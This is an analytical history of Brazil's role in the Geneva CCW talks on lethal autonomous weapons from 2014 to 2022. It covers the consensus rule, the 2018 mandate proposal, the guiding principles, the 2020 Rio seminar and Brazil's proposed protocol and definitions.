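# Brazil's diplomats and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

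## The Geneva expert group and Brazil's first calls for a treaty, to 2019

Since 2014 diplomats have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Brazil has asked them since 2018 to negotiate a treaty that would keep such weapons under human control, but they have not yet agreed on one. At the Review Conference of November 2026, countries promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not commit to binding rules.

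### How the convention makes law

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty joined by 128 states, known as the High Contracting Parties. The convention itself restricts very little. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, calls it an umbrella treaty whose bans and limits are in five protocols. The original three cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States added one on blinding lasers in the 1990s and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

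To add a sixth protocol, a state first proposes one on a weapon that the existing five don't cover. The parties then agree to negotiate, normally by giving a group of experts a mandate, which sets out in writing what the group may do. The group drafts a text, a conference of the parties adopts it, and each state chooses whether to accept it. The protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it, and only for the states that have accepted. The dispute over autonomous weapons in 2018 was about the mandate, because a group with a mandate only to discuss can meet for years without having to draft an article.

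The parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. On autonomous weapons, the expert group first adopts its report by consensus, including its recommendation for the following year's mandate. The annual meeting of the parties then decides, also by consensus, whether to follow that recommendation. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore block it at either stage, without allies or a persuasive case. It can also stop the talks from continuing, since renewing even a modest mandate requires consensus.

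### The expert group and Brazil's unpaid dues

The first three rounds, from 2014 to 2016, were informal meetings at which outside specialists briefed the delegates on technology, law and ethics. France chaired the first and Germany the next two. Brazil's ambassador, Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, chaired the 2014 session on ethical and sociological issues. In December 2016 the parties, with Brazil's support, replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is made up of state delegations rather than independent specialists, and any party may attend. Unlike the earlier meetings, it could make formal recommendations.

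Brazil's unpaid dues were a large part of the reason the talks ran out of money in 2017. In April the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, wrote to Brazil's foreign minister, Aloysio Nunes. Brazil owed the CCW $238,906, or 42 percent of all arrears, and had last paid its dues in 2010. On 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador due to preside over that year's meeting of the parties, cancelled the group's August session for lack of funds. The Arms Control Association (2017) singled out Brazil among the states that had not paid. The campaign's *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017) reports that Brazil owed 86 percent of all arrears under four disarmament treaties, including the CCW.

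Other states were behind on their payments too, and in its letter the campaign also blamed a new United Nations financial procedure. Still, Brazil had supported the creation of the group and then helped cause it to lose half of its first year. The group met once in 2017, in November, and 91 states attended, according to the campaign's review of the year, *2017*.

Brazil's Special Representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva, speaks for the country in these meetings. The ambassador takes instructions from the foreign ministry in Brasília, and the delegation includes military advisers. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota held the post in 2018. A United Nations (2018) list of participants at another CCW conference that year lists him as head of delegation, with a general, Alvani Adão da Silva, as his military adviser.

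### The proposal of August 2018

The group met for ten days in 2018, five in April and five in August, under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. In *One coin, two sides*, written for the campaigners' daily bulletin, Pytlak (2018) reported that Brazil described two camps on the opening day. One supported a binding instrument. The other welcomed deeper discussion but did not accept that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the group's name for its subject) existed or ever would. The second camp is hard to negotiate with, because a state that does not believe these weapons will ever exist has no obvious reason to write law about them.

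In August Brazil submitted two papers. "Areas of Convergence on LAWS", which it wrote alone, covered the common ground among delegations. In the second, Brazil, Austria and Chile asked the parties to set up a group at their annual meeting that November, open to all of them, to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The instrument's stated purpose, in the text the United Nations printed in the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), was "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions in lethal autonomous weapons systems". The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it.

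The short mandate does not define the weapon, list prohibitions or set a deadline, so the negotiators would have had to settle all three. The campaign, by contrast, wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2019.

The debate took place on 29 August. Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, listed the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group and Mexico alongside Austria and Brazil as supporters of a negotiating mandate. Human Rights Watch (2018) also backed a mandate, and repeated Brazil's remark that the world was watching. Acheson, who writes as a campaigner, concluded that the "vast majority" of countries wanted negotiations, but this seems to depend on counting every member of the two blocs as a supporter. Boulanin and colleagues count only 28 states that had individually declared support for a binding instrument, 25 of which were among the CCW's 125 parties at the time. The true level of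 support was probably between a fifth and a large majority, but it made no difference because the convention required consensus.

The United States and Russia said they would reject the mandate. They also rejected France and Germany's compromise, a political declaration with no legal force. Their reasons partly overlapped. The United States argued that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already deals with the problem because it obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. It had also submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology. Christopher Korpela, a lecturer from its military academy, told the group in August that if autonomy makes an attack more lawful and spares people, using it would be more ethical than refusing it. Russia called the whole debate speculative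 and complained that nobody had a working definition.

The complaint about definitions is partly justified. Gill's summary of the year's discussions contains nine different descriptions of the weapon. One describes a machine that goes on learning after launch, and another describes any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty based on the first would cover few weapons, if any, while one based on the second might cover several that armies already own. But states can settle a definition while they negotiate, as the campaign proposed. A definition would also probably not have won over the United States, which had told the group in April that it supported neither a political nor a legal document. Acheson replied more bluntly to the states that called negotiations premature, arguing that the purpose of negotiating early was to stop the weapons from being developed,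 and that waiting until armies had fielded them would defeat it.

The group recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 on the same mandate as before. A German amendment that would at least have directed the talks towards an "Outcome Document" also failed. In November the annual meeting had to approve the recommendation, which gave states a second chance to veto it. Some states wanted twenty days, but Russia insisted on fewer than ten, and the parties settled on seven.

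In the 1990s, when the CCW's amended protocol on mines fell short of a ban, a group of states negotiated the treaty against anti-personnel mines outside the convention, where no opponent could block it. Austria, Brazil and Chile did not propose doing the same for autonomous weapons in 2018. The case for staying in the CCW is that all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to it, and a treaty written elsewhere would not bind the military powers that stayed away. Staying also meant that Brazil had to persuade the governments that least wanted a treaty.

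### A ban, or a duty of control?

In April 2017 the campaign counted nineteen states in favour of a ban, not including Brazil. By March 2018 the list in the campaign's *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018) had grown to 22 and included Brazil. Yet the mandate Brazil proposed five months later contained a duty to keep humans in control, but no ban.

Whether that is a real difference depends on what "ban" means. One speaker in April called the demand for human control and the demand for a prohibition two sides of the same coin. The logic is fairly good, since a law that requires meaningful human control over every attack forbids any weapon that makes such control impossible. The campaign likewise applied the name "lethal autonomous weapons system" only to a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, and it accepted that some weapons with sensors and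 targeting software would fall outside the ban. By that definition it was reasonable to list Brazil. Boulanin and colleagues also use both descriptions, counting the same 28 states first as supporters of a binding instrument and later as supporters of a prohibition.

The two demands differ in detail, though. Austria, Brazil and Chile wrote of human control *in* lethal autonomous weapons systems, which makes sense only if armies may own such weapons under suitable control. As the campaign used the terms, the phrase contradicts itself. The campaign also wanted to outlaw development and production, which the three governments did not mention, so a duty of control could turn out to govern only how soldiers use a weapon. The difference mattered in 2018 because China had just called for a ban on use but not on development or production, and observers still counted it as a supporter of prohibition.

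One weapon that delegations described to the group, an anti-tank artillery shell, shows the difference. The shell releases two smaller munitions over an area. Each scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, fires a metal slug if it detects a target, and otherwise destroys itself. The crew chooses the area, but nobody can call off the attack after the release. The shell had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states, and the presenter argued that, because it was precise, it did less damage than an ordinary explosive warhead would. A ban on every weapon that finds its own target would outlaw it. Under the Brazilian formula, negotiators would first have to decide whether choosing the area amounts to meaningful control over choosing the target, and they could have decided either way.

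In their report, the delegates distinguished three kinds of new law: a comprehensive ban, a mix of prohibitions and restrictions like those in the existing protocols, and a positive requirement of human control. Brazil's text belongs with the last. Brazil evidently wanted binding law, but its 2018 mandate left open how much that law should prohibit, perhaps on purpose, since a vaguer text is easier for more states to sponsor.

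### The guiding principles of 2019

The group's only substantive agreement in August 2018 was a list of ten "possible guiding principles", reached after two days of hard bargaining over the report. In 2019 the group, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added an eleventh, and that November the parties endorsed the whole list. The principles are not binding, and several restate what states already accepted, for instance that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. Two of the eleven mattered most to Brazil.

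Principle (c), which the group added in 2019, concerns human-machine interaction. It builds on Gill's chart from the year before, which showed when people can affect what a weapon does: political direction before a project starts, then research, testing, deployment and training, use (including the option to abort), and a review afterwards. Under the principle, human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and together these should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The amount and quality of interaction needed depend on the operational context and on the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole.

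"Interaction" was a careful choice of word because it did not commit states to either "control" or "judgment". In 2018 Gill had drawn up a list of the terms in use, with six qualifiers (including "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient") and eight nouns (including "participation", "supervision", "control" and "judgment"). The United States preferred "judgment", by which it meant the decisions of commanders and operators about when and how to use a weapon. Brazil and its partners wanted "control", meaning the practical ability to supervise a weapon, intervene and switch it off.

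Principle (d), on accountability, uses firmer language. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any such weapon, in accordance with international law, including by operating it within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The group had already agreed on this wording in 2018. Some delegates had begun to suggest that a weapon's actions might need to be recordable, auditable or explainable, so that investigators could establish who was responsible.

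Neither principle gave Brazil the obligation it had asked for. But (d) can fairly easily be extended to human control, because it makes little sense to hold a commander accountable for an attack the commander could neither foresee nor stop. And once states have accepted in (c) that human involvement should secure compliance with the law, it is fair to ask them how much involvement that takes. Brazil took up the principles in a working paper, "Operationalizing the Guiding Principles", which FUNAG, the foreign ministry's publishing foundation, printed in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020). Brazil called for a protocol in the same year.

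## The Rio de Janeiro seminar of February 2020

In November 2019, the CCW's parties endorsed the guiding principles and gave the expert group two years to work on a "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. The phrase could mean a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices. On 20 February 2020, before the group had met under its new mandate, Brazil hosted a day of talks at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro for many of the people who would debate what the phrase meant.

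The foreign ministry organised the seminar with the navy and FUNAG, the ministry's foundation. It wanted an informal exchange that would help delegations prepare for Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), this was one of the first multilateral meetings on autonomous weapons that a government had organised outside the United Nations. Gonçalo Mourão, by then Brazil's disarmament representative in Geneva, attended, but the ministry's speaker was Ambassador Alessandro Candeas, who ran its defence department in Brasília.

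The three panels dealt in turn with human control, the need for a new protocol and military strategy. The United States sent lawyers from the State Department and the Pentagon. Russia, Germany, Austria and Japan sent foreign ministry officials, and China sent a deputy consul general. The International Committee of the Red Cross joined by Skype. Campaigners, academics and the head of Brazil's defence industry association also spoke.

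FUNAG later published the seminar's talks in a 321-page book, without the questions and answers. Some speakers revised their texts before publication, and the Red Cross's chapter cites a report from June. Vice-Admiral Alfredo Muradas, the navy's director of weapons systems, was on the programme, but the book has no text by him. He could have explained what a protocol would mean for Brazil's own forces.

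### Candeas's case for a protocol

Candeas began by noting that states regulated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and landmines only after these weapons existed. He described autonomous weapons as machines that learn and reprogram themselves, and said states would have to write the rules while engineers were still developing them. If governments waited to see how the technology turned out, it might already be out of control. He thought they had until the end of the decade, after which any agreement would be irrelevant.

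Early regulation is less unusual than Candeas implied. The Austrian ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, pointed out that afternoon that the CCW's parties had banned blinding lasers pre-emptively. If anything, this helps Candeas's case, because it shows that the parties can act before armies field a weapon.

He next claimed that programmers can't write the principles of humanitarian law into code. Distinguishing civilians from combatants, or weighing harm to civilians against military advantage, takes conscience and judgment, and he argued that the strict "if-then" logic of algorithms can't replace either. This is the weakest part of his speech, because the neural networks he had just described learn from examples rather than follow if-then rules. Later that day, the Red Cross made a better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on how the software works.

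Candeas also said that existing law was vague about new technology, including cyberwarfare, hypersonic missiles and weapons in space. He therefore wanted a protocol that included the duty of human control Brazil had proposed in 2018, alongside political declarations and corporate codes of conduct. He did not want to rule out autonomous weapons. He was discussing *jus in bello*, the law on how wars are fought, and he assured the officers present that armies could still seek strategic advantage within it.

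Candeas added that "luckily" nobody had yet deployed these weapons in armed conflict. Earlier in the same opening session, Admiral Alvaro Monteiro of the navy's centre for political and strategic studies had said that their deployment was already a reality in some cases. Each was probably right about the weapon he had in mind. Candeas was talking about machines that teach themselves. The Red Cross's definition does not require a weapon to learn, so it already covers some air defences and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reports that, a year later, a panel of experts told the UN Security Council that one such weapon, the Kargu-2 attack drone, had been deployed in Libya in 2020. The disagreement matters because Candeas's case for acting early depends on states not yet having these weapons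 to give up.

### The American case against "human control"

Amanda Wall, a lawyer at the State Department, opened the first panel. She said the United States is concerned with whether a weapon carries out the intent of its commander and operators. A weapon can fail to do so by hitting the wrong target or by doing too much damage around the right one. It can also fail by attacking a target after circumstances have changed so much that the official who approved it would no longer want the attack. To prevent such failures, a 2012 Pentagon directive requires realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can understand. Designers can also confine a weapon to a set area or have it attack only sources of enemy radar signals.

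Wall expected her audience to think this sounded a lot like human control, but she rejected that term for three reasons. First, nobody agreed on what it meant, and the expert group had heard almost as many descriptions of it as there were delegations. Second, it was of little practical use, because control works differently in each weapon and past treaties had set no general standard for it. Finally, the CCW's protocols exist to make the use of weapons lawful, and control is only one means to that end.

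She argued that taking control away from a person sometimes serves that person's intent better. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The Aegis and Patriot missile defences can strike incoming missiles faster or more accurately than a human gunner. Conversely, an operator who presses a button by reflex on a machine's recommendation has control but exercises no judgment.

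The aircraft example proves little about weapons, because the system does what practically any pilot would want and never has to choose whom to attack. Missile defence is a much closer case, but Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, noted that accidents with ship-borne missile defences had shown that aircraft could fit the profile of a missile. Kathleen Lawand, who headed the Red Cross's arms unit, added that armies tend to keep air defences of this kind away from civilian areas and under constant human supervision. These systems may be acceptable partly because people control them so closely. Advocates of human control would agree that it isn't enough for the operator to press the button by reflex, which is why they add the word "meaningful".

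Wall's complaint about vagueness was fair. Merel Ekelhof of the UN's disarmament research institute had made much the same point that morning, when she asked what control was for, what people should control, and which people. But Minor and Moyes made a serious attempt to define meaningful control. They started from the "target profile", the pattern of sensor data that makes a weapon fire. An anti-vehicle mine, for example, uses a weight above roughly 150 kilograms as the sign of a military vehicle, so many civilian vehicles will also set it off. On their account, commanders have meaningful control only if they know what besides the intended targets fits the profile and can limit where and for how long the weapon searches.

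Minor and Moyes illustrated the limits with two weapons. An anti-tank shell like the one the expert group discussed in 2018 searches about 32,000 square metres, and the CBU-97 bomb, with forty submunitions, covers at least 61,000. Both complete their attack soon after the decision to use them. But if the vehicles under attack are scattered across a town, it is hard to call them a single target or to claim that the commander weighed the risk to civilians around each one. Minor and Moyes wanted to ban weapons that use sensors to target people, along with weapons too complex to control, and to regulate the rest.

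Anja Dahlmann, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, partly supported Wall's second objection. She thought that people always need to understand the situation and have some way to intervene, but that no single level of control would suit every weapon and setting. Her view still allows for a standard, but is a reason to make it general and apply it case by case, as armies already do with proportionality.

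### The dispute over a new protocol

Wall's third objection, that control is only a means, was her best, and Lawand came closest to answering it in the second panel. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may know what type of target it will strike, but not which one, when or where. Yet the law obliges the people who plan and carry out an attack to judge that particular attack. Lawand gave the example of a bridge, which is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A commander can't declare all bridges to be military objectives in advance, so using a weapon that strikes whatever matches its profile of a bridge may be unlawful even if the weapon recognises bridges perfectly. On this view, obeying the law requires some human control.

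Lawand concluded that existing law forbids autonomous weapons that are unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space. That law does not settle how predictable a weapon must be or how closely someone must supervise it. She called for internationally agreed limits to fill this gap but did not insist on a protocol.

Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry saw no gap in existing law. He said that humanitarian law applied in full and that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliged states to review new weapons. He thought it would be more useful to persuade other states to join that protocol, which the United States has not done. He opposed a treaty and a moratorium, and thought even a code of conduct was premature. He repeated Russia's complaint about the lack of a definition, and added that no working examples existed and that humanity's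 understanding of such weapons was "rather approximate". It is hard to see how he could be sure that existing law was adequate for weapons he considered so poorly understood. He could reply that the law's general rules bind every weapon, but Lawand argued that those rules leave open how much control is necessary.

Vorontsov also agreed that human control was fundamental, but Russia still refused to negotiate. This was probably the most discouraging moment of the day for Brazil. Wall had spent much of her talk rejecting the phrase, but Russia accepted it and wouldn't negotiate anyway, so winning the argument with Washington over "control" and "judgment" would not have produced a protocol.

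Michael Biontino, a special adviser to the German foreign office, called the question political and doubted that legal analysis could settle it. He also raised a practical problem that the treaty's advocates had largely overlooked. The CCW's rules on mines and explosive remnants apply only on land, whereas autonomous weapons could also operate in the air, at sea and perhaps in space. He thought it close to impossible for a machine to tell civilians from fighters in a crowded street. At sea or in air-to-air combat, where there would be fewer civilians to harm, a weapon might manage with a database of known targets. A single rule for all these settings could therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

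Biontino also pointed out that a stricter instrument needs a more exact definition. A general understanding of the weapon is enough for a political declaration but not for a verifiable ban, and delegates had barely discussed verification. He proposed to start with the guiding principles, put them into a declaration or code of conduct, and work on a definition in parallel. Germany wanted the world to renounce lethal weapons that operate without human control, but it was not asking for an immediate treaty.

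Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lecturer who also works for Human Rights Watch, wanted a treaty soon. It would contain a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would prohibit weapons that always operate without such control, and possibly those that identify people by weight, heat or sound. Rules would govern the use of all other weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor data. Her treaty would also cover policing, whereas Candeas spoke only of war. Docherty argued that, because of the consensus rule, states should consider leaving the CCW and negotiating independently or through the UN General Assembly.

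Hajnoczi defended the route that Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed in 2018. National weapons reviews, on which Russia relied, usually stay secret, and without a specific rule each government applies its own reading of the law. He added that a negotiating mandate was the logical choice for anyone who wanted to keep the issue in the CCW. This sounds like a mild warning that the issue might otherwise move to another forum. Candeas had given no such warning in the morning, although Brazil had little other leverage over governments that were content to keep talking.

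### Strategy and suspicion

Karl Chang, a Pentagon lawyer, agreed with Candeas that autonomous weapons differ from those that states had regulated before, but drew the opposite conclusion. He suggested that states had found it easy to ban weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays because such weapons had little military value. Autonomy, by contrast, might transform warfare, and its components (computers, software and sensors) are in ordinary civilian use. It could also spare civilians. For instance, a defensive gun that shoots down incoming mortar rounds gives the troops behind it time to think before they fire back.

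Chang's most telling example was a missile that can recognise tanks. The US military classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to search an area for tanks. He asked whether the critics' real concern was a type of weapon or a way of using one. The example raises a real difficulty for a ban on possession, but much less of one for Brazil's duty of control, which can apply to use alone.

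China's Chen Yongcan gave Brazil some encouragement. He thought it debatable whether existing law was adequate, and he supported a short, binding protocol modelled on the one on blinding lasers, provided that states first agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. They had made little progress on that in six years. He also warned against using non-proliferation as an excuse to deny technology to developing countries.

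Roberto Gallo, president of the defence industry association, was worried instead about the suppliers of weapons. In a chapter written with Thiago Carneiro, who headed the foreign ministry's division for defence products, he warned that a supplier could hide a "kill switch" in a weapon and disable it from afar, and might even turn an autonomous weapon against its owner. They recalled that Argentina had fired French Exocet missiles in the Falklands War without the launch codes, and doubted that a buyer could do so today. They proposed a stronger Brazilian arms industry and a new government body to oversee it, but left the legal and moral questions aside.

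A foreign ministry official co-wrote the paper. Candeas's department wanted limits on autonomous weapons, while a colleague argued that Brazil must master the technology or depend on foreigners. The two aims are compatible, and they help explain why Candeas was careful not to ask for a general ban.

### What the seminar changed

The most practical idea of the day came from Janis Karklins, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the expert group in 2020. He told the seminar that he was "not a magician" and could not make countries change their positions. He proposed borrowing a method from the committees that oversee human rights treaties, which write commentaries on how states should carry out particular provisions. Each government would write its own commentary on how it put the eleven guiding principles into practice, and comparing them might reveal common ground. Karklins was already discussing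 the idea privately with governments and used the seminar to test it.

He made the request formally that spring. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) answered on 20 May, quoting his invitation to write on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level". By then the pandemic had delayed the group's meetings, which made written contributions more useful. *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a collection kept by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, includes commentaries from Austria, China, Cuba, France and Germany, among others. In September Karklins, no longer chair, presented a paper on what the commentaries had in common. Human Rights Watch (2020) told the group that the exercise had led to more substantive discussions.

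The seminar clearly influenced the two working papers Brazil contributed that August. In one, Brazil credited the seminar with the point that codes of conduct, market rules and system design can regulate weapons alongside law. Geber Ramalho, a computer scientist from Pernambuco, had made that case in the first panel. He had also explained that artificial intelligence adds a layer of abstraction to software, which makes a machine easier to program but harder to control. Brazil used this argument in its other paper.

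Similar meetings followed. Germany held an online forum on 1 and 2 April, for which more than 300 people from 70 countries registered, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany’s online forum* (2020). In Rio, Austria announced a conference in Vienna for February 2021 and Japan a regional meeting for December, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Global meeting in Buenos Aires*. Candeas called his seminar the first of a chain, and it did come first, but Austria and Japan must have been planning their meetings before they arrived.

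No government changed its position on a treaty as a result of the seminar. Human Rights Watch found "widespread recognition" in Rio that states should concentrate on human control, which is a fair description if it allows for the United States as an exception. In its September statement, *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), the American delegation referred other delegations to its new commentary on the guiding principles and to its 2017 paper on why it did not support a ban. Vorontsov had promised in Rio that Russia would stay active in the expert group, but Russia stayed away from the September session and objected to its mix of remote and in-person attendance. It then insisted that the meeting had "no official status", as Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded.

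## The protocol Brazil proposed, 2020 and 2021

In August 2020, a month before the session that Russia stayed away from, Brazil submitted two working papers in response to Karklins's request for national commentaries on the guiding principles. The papers described the protocol Brazil wanted and how states might arrive at it, but none of Brazil's own rules or weapons. FUNAG printed both papers at the front of its book on the Rio seminar.

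### Four paths and a destination

The first paper, dated 6 August, is a "roadmap" with four paths that states would follow at the same time. The first path was for governments to share their national rules, such as military directives, rules of engagement, requirements for designing and buying weapons, and safeguards against hacking. Brazil expected this to build confidence and reveal common ground that negotiators could turn into law. The second path was a network of legal experts, coordinated through the UN's disarmament research institute. The experts would work out which law already applies to autonomous weapons and where it has gaps, and the group could forward their report to the Review Conference of December 2021. The second path was probably the most important of the four, because Russia and the United States opposed a treaty, arguing that existing law was enough.

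The third path was a series of conferences with companies, scientists and officers on certification, procurement and humanitarian-law benchmarks for engineers building artificial intelligence. Negotiators would presumably learn from them which rules weapons designers could comply with. On the fourth, contacts in foreign and science ministries would exchange doctrines and discuss verification, and regional defence meetings would issue political declarations promising to obey and improve the law. Brazil left defence ministries out of the network, although they write most of the doctrine.

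Brazil did not make clear whether negotiations should wait for all this work. It called the protocol the outcome of the four paths, but in the same sentence it proposed to start negotiating, and it warned that the technology was moving too fast for "long years hesitating". Brazil also did not discuss the risk that a government opposed to a treaty could join the exchanges and conferences and then refuse the last step. Something similar happened a year later. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Portugal proposed a non-binding compendium of existing law, with support from Russia, India, Australia and the United States. Austria replied that academics and campaigners had already done that work, and the Philippines called it a distraction. Brazil's legal network would have gone further than a compendium by also looking for gaps in the law, but the same governments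 could have disputed every gap it found.

Brazil described the protocol in one paragraph. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and specific duties concerning the critical functions. They could ban the production and use of "certain categories" of weapon. The protocol would provide for verification, transparency and enforcement mechanisms, help for governments in applying the rules at home, and review meetings where the parties could update the treaty as the technology changed. Brazil also wanted the rules to avoid dividing countries into "haves" and "have nots".

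Brazil had moved beyond its 2018 mandate proposal, which contained no ban. But it did not name the categories, and the second paper, thirteen days later, added only that states should choose them on ethical and moral grounds. Brazil also did not explain how verification would work. That is a serious omission, because the tank-hunting missile that Karl Chang described in Rio can be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in the next without any change that an inspector could see.

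### Two definitions

In the second paper, Brazil tried to get past what it called the "conceptual trap" of postponing a treaty until everyone agrees on what it covers. It asked the group to adopt a short definition from a 2020 report by the Red Cross and the Stockholm institute: "any weapon system that once activated can select and attack targets without human intervention". It also proposed an addition meant to make the definition more comprehensive. The addition describes an "intelligent" weapon that has an autonomous mode, can recognise patterns in combat, and can learn to operate and to make decisions about finding and engaging targets. It would draw on uploaded databases, its own experience and its own calculations.

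The addition probably makes the definition narrower. Suppose an army sends out a loitering munition that carries a fixed list of twenty radar signals. It circles an area for an hour, compares each signal it detects with the list and dives at the first match. Nobody picks the particular radar it hits, so it clearly meets the short definition. It also has an autonomous mode and recognises simple patterns. But it learns nothing, since the list doesn't change during the flight. A lawyer for the army could make a good case that the longer definition leaves it out. Brazil's wording is unclear enough that someone else could answer that the list is an uploaded database, or that Brazil meant only to describe the most advanced weapons covered by the short definition.

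A munition is even harder to classify if its makers trained a neural network on thousands of pictures of tanks and then froze it before delivery, so that it no longer learns. If the protocol covered only weapons that keep learning in the field, armies could avoid it by freezing the software, which most commanders would probably want anyway.

Brazil emphasised learning because a machine that reprograms itself is unpredictable in the long run and might bypass its instructions. That is a reason to regulate such machines more strictly, but not to exempt the others. Brazil's case for human control mostly doesn't depend on learning. Brazil pointed out that an operator who has activated a "fire and forget" weapon may not be sure what it will hit, or when and where. The same is true of the munition with the fixed list. Brazil would have done better to use only the short definition.

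### Control as the objective standard

In the same paper, Brazil responded to Amanda Wall's argument in Rio for judging a weapon by its commander's intent. It said that states need both control and judgment, at different levels. Judgment is a matter of doctrine, under which commanders decide when to deploy a weapon, which of its modes to enable, and what rules of engagement apply. Control is the operation of the weapon itself, through settings that run from off and stand-by to manual, semi-automatic and automatic. Brazil argued that the group should concentrate on control because military doctrine was outside the group's mandate.

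Brazil called control "objective" and judgment and intent "subjective", apparently meaning that an outsider can check the first but not the others. After an unlawful attack, investigators could establish which mode the weapon was in and whether anyone was able to stop it. Brazil suggested, for instance, requiring a supervisor to enter a password to switch a weapon from semi-automatic to fully autonomous operation, which would leave a record of who made that decision. If a commander's good intentions were enough, there might be nobody to hold responsible when the weapon did something the commander never intended.

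This is a fair answer to part of Wall's case. It gives control a fairly definite meaning, and it shows why intent can't be the whole standard, because a commander whose weapon goes wrong needs some way to stop it. But a password shows only that somebody typed it, and Wall's operator who presses a button by reflex would pass that test. To find out whether the control was meaningful, investigators would have to ask what the supervisor knew and had time to consider, so judgment would still be part of the standard. Brazil wanted people to supervise weapons because people can reason, reflect and make qualitative judgments. By that reasoning, control matters largely because it means someone's judgment can affect the attack, which is close to Wall's point that control is a means.

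Armies apply the rule of proportionality even though the Red Cross's commentary, which Human Rights Watch quotes, accepts that it depends partly on "a subjective evaluation" by commanders. So subjectivity isn't a decisive objection to a standard either. Brazil would have done better to argue that the law depends on a commander's judgment and on a weapon that still responds to it.

### More autonomy in defence than in attack

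Wall had also objected that control differs from weapon to weapon. Brazil partly accepted this by proposing a stricter standard for attack than for defence. In defence, where there may be no time to respond, a weapon could perform some of the critical functions by itself. In attack, especially in populated areas, the protocol should require more human control and limit the weapon's autonomy.

A warship's crew has little more than a minute to identify and shoot down a missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away. They have less time if several arrive together. Under Brazil's rule, the captain could switch the ship's defences to automatic and let them select which missile to hit first, while an officer watched and stayed ready to stop them. An air force planning to strike a headquarters in a city has hours or days. It could not send a weapon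 to search the district for anything resembling a command vehicle. An officer would have to select the target, and someone would have to be able to call off the attack if a school bus pulled up outside.

Both results seem right, but "defence" and "attack" don't quite explain them. The important factors are how much time people have and how many civilians are nearby, and these do not always match the labels. A gun that shoots down rockets above a crowded neighbourhood is defensive, but its shells and the debris may fall on the people below. A drone that hunts submarines in an empty ocean is attacking, yet it endangers hardly any civilians. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions counts an act of violence against the adversary as an attack whether in offence or in defence. Governments also tend to describe their own operations as defensive, so a rule framed in terms of time,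 place and type of target would have been harder to abuse.

### The joint papers of 2021

Formal talks stopped for almost a year. Because Russia kept up its objection to remote attendance, delegates discussed each other's written proposals in informal online sessions from 28 June to 2 July 2021, as Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 1*, recounts. By then Brazil was no longer writing alone. In June it submitted elements for a legally binding instrument together with Chile and Mexico. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists two papers that the three wrote with Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, in *Areas of Alignment* (2021), judged the treaty proposals of that June stronger and more specific than those that states had made the previous September. (IHRC is Harvard Law School's human rights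 clinic.)

The three states formally introduced their paper on 5 August. A year later, two of them, Chile and Mexico, submitted a version based on it, *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022). Brazil did not sign, perhaps because a Brazilian was then chairing the group. The details that follow come from the 2022 version, and Brazil may not have agreed to all of them.

Chile and Mexico would ban the development and use of three kinds of weapon with autonomous functions. The first is a weapon that people cannot control. The second is one that nobody can use lawfully, because it cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, causes unnecessary suffering or has effects that its users cannot limit. The third is a weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Using the second kind is already illegal, so banning it would add little beyond a ban on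 development. The third ban goes further, because it could cover an accurate weapon that has passed its tests if nobody can explain how it picks its targets, as is often the case with neural networks.

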